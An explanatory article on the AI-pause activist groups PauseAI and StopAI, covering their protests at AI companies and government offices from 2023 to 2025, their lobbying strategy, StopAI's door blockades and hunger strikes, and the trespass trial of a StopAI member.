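# Protesting at AI companies or lobbying governments: PauseAI and StopAI, 2023 to 2025

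## The two groups and their protests at AI companies

PauseAI and StopAI are activist groups that want governments to halt development of the most powerful AI systems. PauseAI began in the Netherlands in May 2023 and asks for a pause until developers can show that such systems are safe. StopAI began in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2024 and asks for a permanent ban. Both became known for protests outside the offices of AI companies, especially OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. PauseAI keeps its protests legal, while StopAI's members have blocked doors and accepted arrest.

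The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, brought the idea of a pause to the public with an open letter in March 2023. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 27,000 people had signed by late May. PauseAI took the idea to governments instead. In the announcement of an early protest, PauseAI (2023) argued that companies would not give up their competitive positions voluntarily and that no country wanted to stop first, so governments would have to impose a pause together.

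A pause in this sense is a halt to training more powerful general AI until it can be done safely and under democratic control. It would apply to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. PauseAI's British chapter describes a version in which an international agency would decide when training could resume. Governments could enforce this halt because only a few firms supply the advanced chips that training needs.

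### Who the groups are

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, put his job on hold to found PauseAI in Utrecht, according to PauseAI's *About Us*. PauseAI's *Legal Information* dates the foundation behind the group to 13 February 2024, by which time the group had already held a dozen protests. Meindertsma now chairs the board, and Maxime Fournes is chief executive. The Future of Life Institute, whose letter inspired the group's name, has become its largest single funder, according to Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Fortune, 2026).

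PauseAI US has the same main demand but is a separate organisation. Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist who previously worked on wild-animal welfare, founded and runs it. Miller (2026) writes in *One Year of PauseAI UK* that PauseAI US collaborates only informally with the rest of the network. Joseph Miller leads PauseAI UK, which was a division of the global body until PauseAI adopted a federal model, in which chapters form their own legal entities and raise their own money. These are small operations. The British chapter, for example, costs about £100,000 a year, including staff.

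Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded StopAI after spending time in PauseAI circles. Reichstadter already had a record of civil disobedience. In 2022 he chained himself to a security fence and climbed a Washington bridge to protest the Supreme Court's abortion ruling. Kirchner had organised under the name "No AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that could match or outperform people at nearly every task). On 12 February 2024 he and PauseAI US protested together outside OpenAI.

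The partnership did not last. PauseAI US said in a November 2025 statement that Kirchner and Reichstadter had wanted to take illegal direct action, such as chaining themselves to OpenAI's doors, and founded StopAI because PauseAI's leaders refused. A user of the Effective Altruism Forum posted the statement alongside WIRED's report of a threat against OpenAI's staff. Elmore told Goldman, "I kicked them out." Both accounts come from Elmore's side, though they fit StopAI's later conduct reasonably well. PauseAI US makes its volunteers sign an agreement to obey the law and remain non-violent. At its protests, organisers turn away signs with imagery such as blood, and one volunteer is assigned to keep the pavement clear.

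The groups differed over AGI itself as well as tactics. At the time of the joint protest, PauseAI was open to AGI if someone could build it safely, whereas No AGI strongly opposed it, according to The Decoder's *Pause AI and No AGI activists protest against AGI outside OpenAI office*. A good enough safety case would therefore resolve PauseAI's objection, but not necessarily StopAI's. In a 2024 press release quoted by WIRED, a StopAI organiser said he would find life "not worth living" if AI replaced people in scientific discovery and in their jobs, which even a perfectly safe system could do.

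Neither founder remains in StopAI. The group expelled Kirchner in November 2025, accusing him of assaulting a fellow member and renouncing non-violence. It says it also removed Reichstadter that year. Its current leaders say they are committed to non-violence.

### Venue, addressee and audience

Arguments about protests at AI companies often confuse the venue (where the protesters stand), the addressee (whoever they ask to act) and the audience (whoever they hope to influence by being seen there). The same company can be all three, but it doesn't have to be.

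On 23 May 2023, five PauseAI members protested outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, where the company was hosting an event on AI, and one held a placard about a ten per cent risk of extinction, as Volpicelli (2023) reported for Politico in *The rag-tag group trying to pause AI in Brussels*. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, but PauseAI directed its main demands at "our governments (and the EU, specifically)", which it wanted to hold a summit on AI risk and to pause development. Its secondary request was for Microsoft to take responsibility and support a pause. PauseAI did not name an audience, but it wrote a press release in Dutch and English, which suggests that it hoped to reach newspaper readers at least as much as the people going in and out of the building.

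Protesters at a government building may also be addressing another body. In July 2023 PauseAI went to the British Foreign Office to press the United Nations Security Council for a pause. A single protest can address several groups. For its international protest of 13 May 2024, PauseAI (2024) asked policymakers to ban companies from building superintelligence, companies to support a pause in principle, and guests at the coming Seoul summit to put safety before economic growth.

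### The protests from 2023 to 2025

Most of these protests have a published announcement but no headcount. PauseAI (2023) hoped for up to 30 people at the first one, held at Google DeepMind's London office in May 2023. A picket at OpenAI began that same weekend. Its organisers called it the first AI safety protest in history (*San Francisco's 3-Day Picket*, 2023), although the London protest had started a day earlier. *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever* announced demonstrations in seven places for 21 October 2023, but these also have no headcount.

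When reporters gave crowd sizes, they were small. The Decoder wrote of "dozens" at OpenAI in February 2024. In May 2024 people protested in thirteen countries, but only about 20 gathered outside the technology ministry in London, according to TIME's *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development* (2024). Miller says that until mid-2025 the British chapter's largest protest had drawn fewer than 50 people. PauseAI (2025) described its June 2025 protest at DeepMind as its biggest yet but gave no figure. Turnout grew later. Miller counts about 300 people at a London march in February 2026, which PauseAI UK organised with a group concerned with AI's present harms.

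PauseAI called an international protest for November 2024 to coincide with a San Francisco meeting of government AI safety institutes, which test AI models. Trim (2024), in *PauseAI Protest at UVic*, invited students in Canada to join. The plans also included a protest at Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models. WIRED mentions demonstrations outside Anthropic by people from these groups but gives no dates, so it is uncertain whether the planned protest there took place.

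StopAI's best-documented blockade took place in February 2025, when police arrested three people, including Reichstadter, at OpenAI's doors, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. FOX LA's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters* reports that the group wanted OpenAI to close and the government to ban AGI permanently. That September, three people went on hunger strike outside AI companies. Reichstadter's strike at Anthropic lasted 30 days, Futurism reported. In *Hunger strike 2 this time in front of DeepMind*, Michaël Trazzi appealed to DeepMind's managers, directors and employees.

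The main protests of the three years, with those that were not officially PauseAI's in italics in the second column, were these:

| Date | Organiser | Venue | Turnout | Demand | Addressee | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19–22 May 2023 | PauseAI | Google DeepMind, London | No count | Moratorium on AGI; a summit | AI companies; governments | PauseAI |
| From 20 May 2023 | PauseAI | OpenAI, San Francisco | No count | A summit; support for a pause | Policymakers; OpenAI | *San Francisco's 3-Day Picket* |
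| 23 May 2023 | PauseAI | Microsoft, Brussels | 5 | A summit; a pause | Governments, especially the EU | Volpicelli; PauseAI |
| June–August 2023 (six protests) | PauseAI | UN, New York; Parliament Square and ministries, London; The Hague | No count | A summit or a pause | Governments; the UN | PauseAI |
| 29 September 2023 | *Not officially PauseAI* | Meta, San Francisco | No count | No more open release of model weights | Meta | PauseAI (date and status) |
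| 21 October 2023 | PauseAI and collaborators | Seven places in six countries | No count | A pause | Governments, before the Bletchley summit | *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever* |
| 1 November 2023 | PauseAI | Bletchley Park, during the first AI Safety Summit | No count | A pause | Governments at the summit | PauseAI |
| 12 February 2024 | PauseAI US, with No AGI | OpenAI, San Francisco | Dozens | End military work; stop developing AGI; outside regulation | OpenAI; regulators | The Decoder |
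| 13 May 2024 | PauseAI | Thirteen countries | About 20 in London | Regulation; a pause | Governments, before the Seoul summit; companies | TIME; PauseAI |
| November 2024 | PauseAI | Several places; Anthropic announced, unconfirmed | No count | International regulation; a pause | Governments meeting in San Francisco | Trim |
| February 2025 | PauseAI | Several countries | No count | Safety as the focus of the Paris summit | Governments at the summit | PauseAI |
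| February 2025 | *StopAI* | OpenAI, San Francisco | No count; 3 arrests | Close OpenAI; ban AGI permanently | OpenAI; US government | FOX LA; Transformer |
| 30 June 2025 | PauseAI | Google DeepMind, London | No count; its largest to date | Prompt safety reports; named outside testers | Google DeepMind | PauseAI |
| September 2025 | *Individual hunger strikers* | Anthropic, San Francisco; Google DeepMind, London | 3 strikers | Stop the race to more powerful AI | The companies' managers and staff | Transformer; *Hunger strike 2 this time in front of DeepMind* |
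| December 2025 | PauseAI | Amsterdam | No count | Stop supplying developers of superintelligence | Dutch government; the chip-machine maker ASML | PauseAI |

Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, wrote in late 2025 that PauseAI had mainly organised small protests outside AI companies' offices. "Small" is a fair description, but the locations do not match the list of protests that PauseAI kept up to February 2024. PauseAI marks two of the fifteen entries, the one at Meta and one at University College London, as not officially its own. Only four of the remaining thirteen took place at a company's office. Seven took place at a parliament, a ministry, the United Nations or the Bletchley summit, or in The Hague, where the Dutch government sits. The other two were the international protest of October 2023 and a picket at a Melbourne convention centre where Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive,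 was speaking.

Protesters at AI companies' offices at first directed their demands mainly at governments. All three of PauseAI's protests at company offices in May 2023 included a call for a summit, which only governments could convene. A company became a main addressee in February 2024, when protesters at OpenAI wanted it to drop its work with the Pentagon and stop developing AGI, though they also wanted outside regulation. The June 2025 protest at Google DeepMind focused most on what the company itself could do. PauseAI still named a moratorium as its ultimate goal, but Google DeepMind could have met all three of the specific demands it made that day without any government passing a law.

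## Why PauseAI protests at companies while asking governments to act

PauseAI's theory of change, its account of how its actions should lead to a pause, gives the decisive role to governments. The case for protesting at companies anyway has five premises:

1. Competition stops any single company or country from pausing alone.
2. A pause therefore has to come from an international treaty, or from the few firms that supply AI chips.
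3. Politicians will act only when voters visibly care.
4. Protests show that voters care, bring in members and win news coverage.
5. A company's door makes the clearest story.

The first four appear in the global organisation's own documents. The fifth comes mostly from Holly Elmore of PauseAI US.

### Why the pause has to come from governments

PauseAI's *Theory of Change* says companies and countries are reluctant to stop first because a company can charge far more for the best model and a country that leads can gain strategic and economic power. In an early 2024 interview, The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, Elmore agreed that a pause "pretty much has to be government". She is less strict about countries moving together and thinks the United States should go first, partly because China may be racing only to keep up.

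One of the two routes PauseAI sees to an international pause is for a small group of countries to open treaty negotiations at a summit, with others joining later. PauseAI's precedents are the bans on blinding laser weapons and on CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. These precedents are fairly weak, since neither treaty required governments to give up something they expected to decide the balance of economic and military power.

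The other route runs through the chip supply chain. Nvidia designs most of the chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML. PauseAI argues that a halt at any of the three would stop the whole AI industry. This overstates Nvidia's position, because Google trains Gemini on chips it designs itself, though those chips also depend on ASML's machines. PauseAI would lobby both these suppliers and the governments with leverage over them.

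PauseAI's plan includes companies that could bring about a pause by themselves, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are not among them. The December 2025 protest in Amsterdam, which concerned ASML, follows directly from the plan. To justify a protest at an AI developer, PauseAI also has to explain how it would get a government to act.

### What PauseAI wants politicians to see

Matilda da Rui, deputy director of PauseAI UK, and Maxime Fournes made that argument in 2026 in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. They describe a conference that PauseAI held at the European Parliament that February, where Saskia Bricmont, a member of the Parliament, agreed with PauseAI's position but asked for more public support. They think her situation is typical. A politician may believe everything in a good briefing and still do nothing, because industry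 is pushing against action, colleagues are waiting to see who looks foolish, and constituents never mention the subject.

One politician's remark is weak evidence, and asking for more public support is also a polite way to decline. Governments also sometimes act without a movement behind them. Da Rui and Fournes acknowledge that countries agreed on a moratorium on human cloning without a strong constituency for it, though they think the incentives to continue are much stronger with AI. Elmore told The Inside View that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI "came out of nowhere".

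PauseAI has also given two accounts of what politicians lack. In *Theory of Change*, it says the core problem is that they lack information and haven't absorbed the danger emotionally, which volunteers could remedy with meetings and emails. Da Rui and Fournes think politicians often have the information but lack an incentive to act. Each account may be true of different politicians, but the second gives a much stronger reason to protest.

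Da Rui and Fournes explain PauseAI's role using a scheme from Bill Moyer, a social movement strategist who argued that lasting movements need people in four roles. Citizens treat the concern as normal and legitimate. Reformers work inside institutions and draft policy. Rebels force the issue onto the public agenda through defiance. Change agents organise citizens and win over the majority. PauseAI's activists may look like rebels when they protest outside an office, but the group claims the role of change agent and leaves most policy drafting to specialist organisations. Da Rui and Fournes write that it uses protests as "signalling devices for the size and seriousness of the constituency".

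A small crowd suggests that a movement has few supporters. Da Rui and Fournes rely on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who held that movements impress leaders through worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. Two dozen protesters may show commitment, but they give a politician concerned with numbers little reason to worry. Elmore thinks organisers have to accept small crowds at the start, since everything she has organised began small and grew. A larger problem is that PauseAI had no organised presence in Asia when da Rui and Fournes wrote, although its plan depends on an agreement that would have to include China.

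### Does a company's door make the clearest story?

Elmore based her preference for company protests on two protests she organised in San Francisco in autumn 2023. At the first, about 25 people stood outside Meta to oppose its open release of model weights, the trained parameters that let anyone run a model. The second was the city's part in the international protest before the British AI safety summit. The Meta protest drew far more press, almost more than she could handle. She told The Inside View that journalists found a conflict with a company more interesting than a discussion of what governments should do, and that this was partly why she chose OpenAI for her next protest.

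Two cases can't show that the venue made the difference, though they can show that 25 people outside a company are enough to interest reporters. The Meta protest came first, and Elmore suspects that novelty helped, though she said, "I have not cracked what makes the media interested." Many of the journalists also already had complaints about Meta, and the protest gave them an occasion to air them. The second protest took place in a park and concerned a summit on another continent, so comparing the two doesn't test protesting at a company against protesting at a government ministry.

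Coverage of other small protests doesn't settle the question either. Politico reported on a protest by five people outside Microsoft's office in Brussels, which fits Elmore's view, but TIME covered the protests of May 2024, when about 20 people stood outside a ministry in London. The subject of the coverage also matters, because readers may learn very little about a treaty from a story about a quarrel with Meta.

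### OpenAI, February 2024: a complaint about military work

Elmore timed the protest of 12 February 2024 for the end of the working day so that protesters could speak to OpenAI's employees as they left. She told The Inside View that a group of PauseAI's size probably had "outsized leverage" over employees and potential recruits. OpenAI's staff had high pay, interesting work and public admiration. If protesters could reduce that admiration, a few people might turn down jobs there.

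Unlike the theory about voters, this one doesn't need a government. Elmore's interviewer doubted it. OpenAI's employees had rallied behind Sam Altman when the board tried to dismiss him in November 2023, and the interviewer thought outside pressure might only make them angrier. Elmore accepted that her disapproval wouldn't outweigh a job people loved, but thought it might sway marginal cases.

Elmore had planned a general protest about six weeks ahead. Then OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy, and news followed that it would work with the Pentagon. Elmore explains in *Holly Elmore's Shortform* that this became the "small ask", a topical demand that gives reporters a reason to write, while the "big ask" remained a pause. She connected the two in comments to VentureBeat, saying that OpenAI had boasted that its board could fire Altman, that the board had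 failed to do so, and that the company had now changed its policy on military use. She argued that if OpenAI could drop its own rules whenever they became inconvenient, it needed outside regulation.

The publicity contained a serious error. Elmore had written that OpenAI had changed its charter, which sets out its mission, but it had changed only the usage policy for its public services. She spent hours correcting the error before the protest and added a note to the corrected versions.

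Mikhail Samin, who attended the protest, objected that the corrected message still misled people. It described the Pentagon as a client but didn't mention that OpenAI had announced open-source cybersecurity work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and talks about preventing suicide among veterans. OpenAI's policy still barred customers from using its services to develop weapons. Samin reported that one person lost interest in attending after learning these details, and that three or four pro-Palestinian activists came because of the military claim.

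In the forum exchange *I made a mistake*, a second critic, who helps run the website LessWrong, argued that a usage policy mainly binds a company's customers, so changing it doesn't break a promise to the public. He also worried that if he went to a pause protest, organisers would count him as a supporter of some unrelated demand.

Elmore replied that she had never meant to suggest OpenAI was doing weapons work. She thought cybersecurity could be a first step towards it, so the demand to drop military clients still made sense to her. She conceded that with more thought she would have removed the language accusing OpenAI of hypocrisy. Samin had warned her about the wording about two weeks before the protest, and they disagreed afterwards about how clear his warning had been.

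The critics seem right about the effect, whatever Elmore intended, because most people who read that an AI company has taken the Pentagon as a client will think of weapons. Company protests are easy to report because their message is simple, but that simplicity also made it easy to leave out a detail that changed some people's minds about coming. The complaint about the Pentagon was also not closely tied to the main demand, since OpenAI could have dropped every military client and gone on training larger models.

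### Google DeepMind, June 2025: a complaint about broken promises

PauseAI's complaint at Google DeepMind was closer to its main demand. Google had signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024. Signatories promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it, to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", and to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders were involved in testing.

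Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without publishing a safety report. PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* gives a timeline of what followed. On 3 April, Google's head of product for Gemini explained that the release was "experimental". On 9 April, Google didn't answer when Fortune (2025) asked whether the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, had examined this one. Google's first report, published on 16 April, didn't mention outside testing. On 28 April, Google added a reference to external testers but didn't name them.

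PauseAI said Google's late report violated the spirit of its promise to assess risks before deployment, and that its silence about government testing broke its transparency promise outright. The second charge is stronger. Google could reasonably say that it had tested the model before release and published the results later, but declining to answer a question about the role of governments is harder to reconcile with a promise to explain that role.

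PauseAI advertised the 30 June protest as likely to draw more than 100 people. PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* lists the three demands: that Google treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, set a timetable for safety reports, and name the government agencies and other outsiders who test each model.

Volunteers then emailed their members of parliament, and on 29 August the British chapter published the same demands as an open letter. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to Google DeepMind's chief executive, has 63 signatories from more than ten parties. Only 14 sat in the 650-member House of Commons, with another 22 in the House of Lords and 27 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. It was still a striking result for such a small group, and politicians who would probably not have signed a call for a pause could sign this letter.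 The result counts against Elmore's earlier comment to The Inside View that small demands felt "performative" and had never won her a recruit or a news story.

The letter also departed from PauseAI's theory, in which voters press politicians to bind companies by law. Here they persuaded politicians to ask a company to keep a voluntary promise. Joseph Miller tried to reconcile the two when he told TIME that "voluntary commitments are just not working" and called for "real regulation". He also said that PauseAI UK had picked Google because DeepMind was nearby, and other companies had similar lapses. TIME noted that xAI had published no safety report for its Grok 4 model.

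Google DeepMind said that it was fulfilling its commitments. But it also told TIME what it had not told Fortune in April, that the AI Security Institute had received Gemini 2.5 Pro, though only after the public release. It named three other outside testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. This disclosure is the best evidence that the campaign changed anything at Google. TIME had the letter before publication and was reporting on it when Google answered, so the disclosure is closely linked to the campaign, although a journalist's question prompted it.

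Other changes are harder to credit to the campaign. Google published a longer technical report on the model in late June, but it had promised one in May, according to Nolan's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (2025). Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Its launch post, Pichai's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, states that the AI Security Institute had early access and names the same three testers, which meets part of PauseAI's third demand. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), published the same month, describes tests by outsiders but identifies those who examined chemical and biological risks only as "the third party evaluator(s)".

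PauseAI UK has pointed out that the early access came a couple of months after its letter. The order of events does not prove that the letter caused it, and there are other good explanations:

- Google had given the institute earlier generations of Gemini, as Fortune reported, so it may have been returning to its usual practice.
- The institute had been working with the company for two years, according to the AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*.
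- Google DeepMind promised the institute "priority technical access" to its frontier models in the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind*, and talks towards such an agreement could have produced early access without any protest.

A comparison with companies that PauseAI UK did not target would help. In January 2026, a parliamentarian asked the government whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute the same access, but the minister declined to give a "running commentary", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

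The campaign reached Parliament on 10 December 2025, in a debate on AI safety in Westminster Hall, where MPs can discuss a topic but not vote on it. PauseAI UK says it proposed the debate, sent every MP a memo and drafted some of the speeches. Iqbal Mohamed, who had signed the letter, opened the debate by thanking Miller and a colleague for their help (Parallel Parliament, 2025). He asked for an AI bill and perhaps a dedicated select committee, but not for a pause. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, told him that the responsible minister had promised legislation where it was needed but had not committed to an AI bill.

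### Lobbying and budgets

Both organisations also lobby politicians directly. Felix De Simone, who had worked on environmental campaigns, began lobbying in Washington for PauseAI US in August 2024. By that November he had spoken to 16 congressional offices from both parties, focusing on committees that deal with technology. He planned to visit more than 50 others over the next six months and to hold briefings for staff on extinction risk, a pause and international coordination. He reported that many of the offices had never heard of the risk that people could lose control of AI. His report fits the older view in *Theory of Change*, that politicians lack information, better than the newer one about incentives.

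A prospective donor asked what PauseAI US's lobbying added when several other groups were already talking to Congress. Elmore answered that those groups relied on prestige or money, whereas PauseAI US could point to grassroots support. De Simone added that most of the other groups worked on domestic rules and he was arguing for a treaty. If Elmore is right, the lobbying depends on the protests, or at least on the members they bring in.

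Very little of PauseAI's money goes directly to protests. In late 2024 PauseAI US expected to spend about $300,000 a year, including $260,000 on salaries and at most $15,000 on events of all kinds. Its budget doesn't separate staff time spent on protests from staff time spent on lobbying. The global organisation had spent less than $600,000 across more than 15 countries since 2023, according to da Rui and Fournes, who expected its funds to run out in October 2026.

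The European Parliament conference of February 2026 was PauseAI's most prominent lobbying event. It followed two days of training for organisers. The speakers included Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, and Brando Benifei, a leading author of the EU's AI Act. Several volunteers later met their own representatives.

PauseAI UK has been lobbying for much smaller measures than a pause. One is an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would create a way to tell the AI Security Institute about attacks that use AI in new ways. Another is a law making developers liable for harm. The group supports these measures partly on their merits and partly because they could give it more influence and credibility with politicians.

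## Why StopAI blocked the doors of OpenAI

StopAI announced in October 2024 that its members would sit down in front of OpenAI's gate in San Francisco at noon on the 21st. After each arrest they would come back and block it again, until a court kept them in custody. PauseAI hoped that lawful protest would move voters and that voters would move politicians. StopAI gave three other reasons for what it planned:

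- A small group that kept blocking AI companies' offices and data centres could stop the development of AGI by itself.
- If its members pleaded necessity at trial and won, they could go on blocking doors legally.
- Blockades would show worried members of the public that they could act too.

In an undated notice for a protest at OpenAI, StopAI also demanded that the US government shut the company down, close any other company building AGI and ban AGI permanently. These demands suggest that StopAI didn't expect to stop AGI by blocking doors alone.

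### Could a small group stop the work?

The announcement called this very easy. Remmelt Ellen, one of StopAI's organisers, claimed much less when he posted the announcement online. He thought a few people at the gate could make trouble for OpenAI and draw attention to its recklessness, but that stopping AI would take many communities acting together to restrict the data, labour and hardware that companies need and the uses they sell.

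Ellen's version is far more plausible. Blocking an office door doesn't interrupt a training run in a data centre in another state, staff can work from home, and OpenAI's rivals would carry on. A small group also soon runs out of activists if its members keep returning until a judge detains them.

StopAI blocked OpenAI's doors repeatedly between October 2024 and February 2025. Some members already faced charges from 2024 when they returned on 22 February. Sam Kirchner announced through a bullhorn that they would lock the doors and try to prevent OpenAI from building AGI, according to KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial*. Guido Reichstadter put a steel chain through the door handles, then sat down in front with others, including Wynd Kaufmyn, who had taught at City College of San Francisco for about forty years.

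The blockade took place on a Saturday, when the offices were closed, so it can't have delayed much work. Police officers told the protesters that they were on private property but could continue if they moved a few feet to the public pavement, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*. The protesters refused, and the officers cited them and cut the chain. Reichstadter judged the campaign by its publicity, telling KQED that the blockades had "gotten attention around the world".

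### The claim that extinction is almost certain

To show that the public was on its side, StopAI cited a 2023 poll in which 63 per cent of Americans said regulators should actively prevent superintelligent AI. Ellen doubted the poll meant much, because answering one takes no commitment, and he expected most Americans did not yet feel strongly about the issue. If he was right, StopAI had to persuade people as well as encourage those who already agreed.

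StopAI said that AGI had a more than 99 per cent chance of causing human extinction. Its reason was that no experiment or mathematical proof could show that AGI would never pursue something fatal to people. The lack of proof is a reason for caution, but it doesn't support a figure of 99 per cent, because a system that nobody can prove safe may still be safe.

Ellen admitted that the press release made a leap here, then gave a longer argument. Self-maintaining machines would need different conditions from people, including temperatures and chemicals that would kill us. The components best at surviving and being copied would become more common, much as in natural selection, and no control system could catch all of their harmful effects. Over a long enough period, these failures would become lethal.

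One critic pointed to semiconductor factories, which are highly automated but don't accumulate failures until everyone inside is dead, because people and machines notice errors and correct them. The critic also thought developers could change the incentives so that harmless systems did better than dangerous ones. Ellen replied that a factory needs living workers and an economy full of people to supply it, so it can't keep running if it becomes too deadly, while an AGI that could maintain itself would have no such limit. This difference is a good reason to fear a self-sufficient AI more than a factory, but it doesn't establish that every attempt to control such an AI would fail, which the 99 per cent figure more or less requires.

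Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK told StopAI that he respected what it was doing but strongly wished it would drop the claim. He argued that even its natural supporters in PauseAI would have to say that they broadly agreed with StopAI but didn't think extinction was certain. Another reader warned that people would look up what experts thought, find that only a fringe believed the figure, and dismiss the group as cranks. Ellen thanked this reader and broadly accepted the criticism of the press release, but continued to defend the reasoning behind the figure.

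StopAI could have made its case without the number, because in the same announcement it cited surveys in which AI experts put the risk at 14 to 30 per cent. Ellen thought his colleague had combined two surveys badly, but most people would find even 14 per cent alarming. StopAI was more careful in its undated protest notice, where it quoted other people's estimates, from 19 per cent in a poll of researchers to 99.99 per cent from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

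### The hunger strikes of September 2025

Reichstadter's next widely reported protest was a hunger strike rather than a blockade. He had also fasted for two weeks in April 2022 outside the offices of the mayor of Miami-Dade County to draw attention to climate change, according to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026).

On 2 September 2025 Reichstadter delivered a letter asking Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to stop developing the technology and do everything in his power to end the global race. If Amodei wouldn't, Reichstadter wanted him to meet "face-to-face as a human being" and explain what gave him the right to endanger society, as Reichstadter put it in California Insider's *Man goes on hunger strike in San Francisco*. Adding the meeting was clever because Anthropic could not cite competition as a reason to refuse it.

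Amodei did not respond. Reichstadter gave up after 30 days. He later said in Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* that he did so because his "body was beginning to shut down".

The press generally treated Reichstadter's hunger strike as one of StopAI's actions. Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet fasted outside Google DeepMind in London as individuals. The San Francisco Standard (2025) reported that Trazzi fainted and stopped on the advice of two doctors, while Sheremet planned to continue. Google released Gemini 3 Pro two months later, so the two men evidently did not get the halt to the AI race they wanted.

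### The necessity defence

A defendant who pleads necessity admits the act but argues that it was needed in an emergency to prevent a greater harm. Climate activists had tried this defense with mixed results. StopAI hoped that winning would let its members block AI companies "to our heart's content". A reader of the announcement objected that an acquittal sets no binding precedent, and that police could still remove the protesters and OpenAI could still sue them. The reader was right, though a run of acquittals might have made prosecutors reluctant to bring charges.

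The defence was also hard to win. In California the defendant has to show, among other things, that there was an emergency, that there was no adequate legal alternative, and that a reasonable person would have thought the act necessary to prevent the harm. Each of these was a problem for StopAI:

- Ellen's argument for near-certain extinction concerned the very long run, and he thought it made no sense to expect AGI within a year. He wanted the defendants to testify about harms that OpenAI was already causing as well. Kaufmyn told KQED that there was a credible risk of extinction "within the next one to three years", which is closer to an emergency but harder to prove.
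- The police had offered the protesters a legal alternative a few feet away.
- It is difficult to see what harm anyone could prevent by chaining the doors of a closed office.

Kirchner, Reichstadter and Kaufmyn readily admitted blocking the doors and said they were going to court to publicise their cause. In November 2025 a member of their defence team served Sam Altman with a subpoena while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre. The defendants wanted him to testify about the dangers of AI. Altman's lawyers fought the subpoena, and the court quashed it in December. Kaufmyn told Gazetteer SF that she hoped to reissue it.

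Only Kaufmyn had gone on trial by June 2026, when a jury convicted her of four misdemeanours. The San Francisco District Attorney lists them as interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse at a riot.

It is unclear whether the judge let the jury consider a necessity defence. Kaufmyn's lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to argue it, but the judge had not decided whether to allow it when the trial opened. Stuart Russell, who also spoke at PauseAI's European Parliament conference, testified as an expert witness, so the jurors probably heard something about the risks of AI. According to an Israeli report, ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026), the jurors were not persuaded that fear of AI justified breaking the law, which suggests they weighed the defence. But a judge can admit such testimony and still tell jurors to disregard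 necessity, and the District Attorney's announcement does not mention the defence.

StopAI had said that the trial would be the first in history to ask ordinary jurors about the threat of extinction. But if the judge ruled out the defence, the jurors would decide only whether Kaufmyn had sat in front of a chained door and refused to move, which she did not dispute.

The court sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, of which she expected to serve seven. She could work off her fines and fees with 128 hours of community service, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. Mishaan said the judge had dismissed the count of interfering with a business because of free-speech concerns, although press reports in August still included it. StopAI had hoped the courts would give it the freedom to return to OpenAI's doors, but the court ordered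 Kaufmyn to stay at least 20 yards from the company's headquarters. Mishaan planned to challenge that order.

Reichstadter was already under a similar order. Police arrested him at OpenAI again in December 2025, and he was in jail without bond the next day. He was free by the time Kaufmyn's trial opened, and spoke at StopAI's press conference that morning. Gazetteer SF described him as still affiliated with the group, although StopAI says it removed him in 2025. No verdict in his own case is known. Kirchner missed a hearing on 21 November 2025, and a judge issued a warrant for his arrest. When Kaufmyn's trial opened, nobody in StopAI had seen Kirchner since he disappeared.

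The trial attracted little attention. About 20 StopAI members attended the press conference on its first morning, and Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet that came. Kaufmyn's imprisonment in August attracted much more, because she was apparently the first person jailed for protesting against AI development. She spoke from jail in Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity* about surveillance, the war in Gaza, lost jobs and suicides as well as extinction.

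It is harder to tell whether StopAI's example led anyone else to act. On 10 August 2026, a few days before Kaufmyn's sentence began, 13 students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours until police arrested them (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*). They had no known connection with StopAI, and by then many people had their own reasons to be angry with OpenAI.

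StopAI was also turning towards government. After her sentencing, Kaufmyn told Gazetteer SF that the group had begun demonstrating outside City Hall because legislators were "the ones that need to stop those companies". She was especially hopeful about Rafael Mandelman, the president of the city's board of supervisors, who had once come to her divorce party. Her reasoning is close to PauseAI's, though city supervisors have far less power over AI development than Congress.

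### The lockdown of November 2025 and the attack of April 2026

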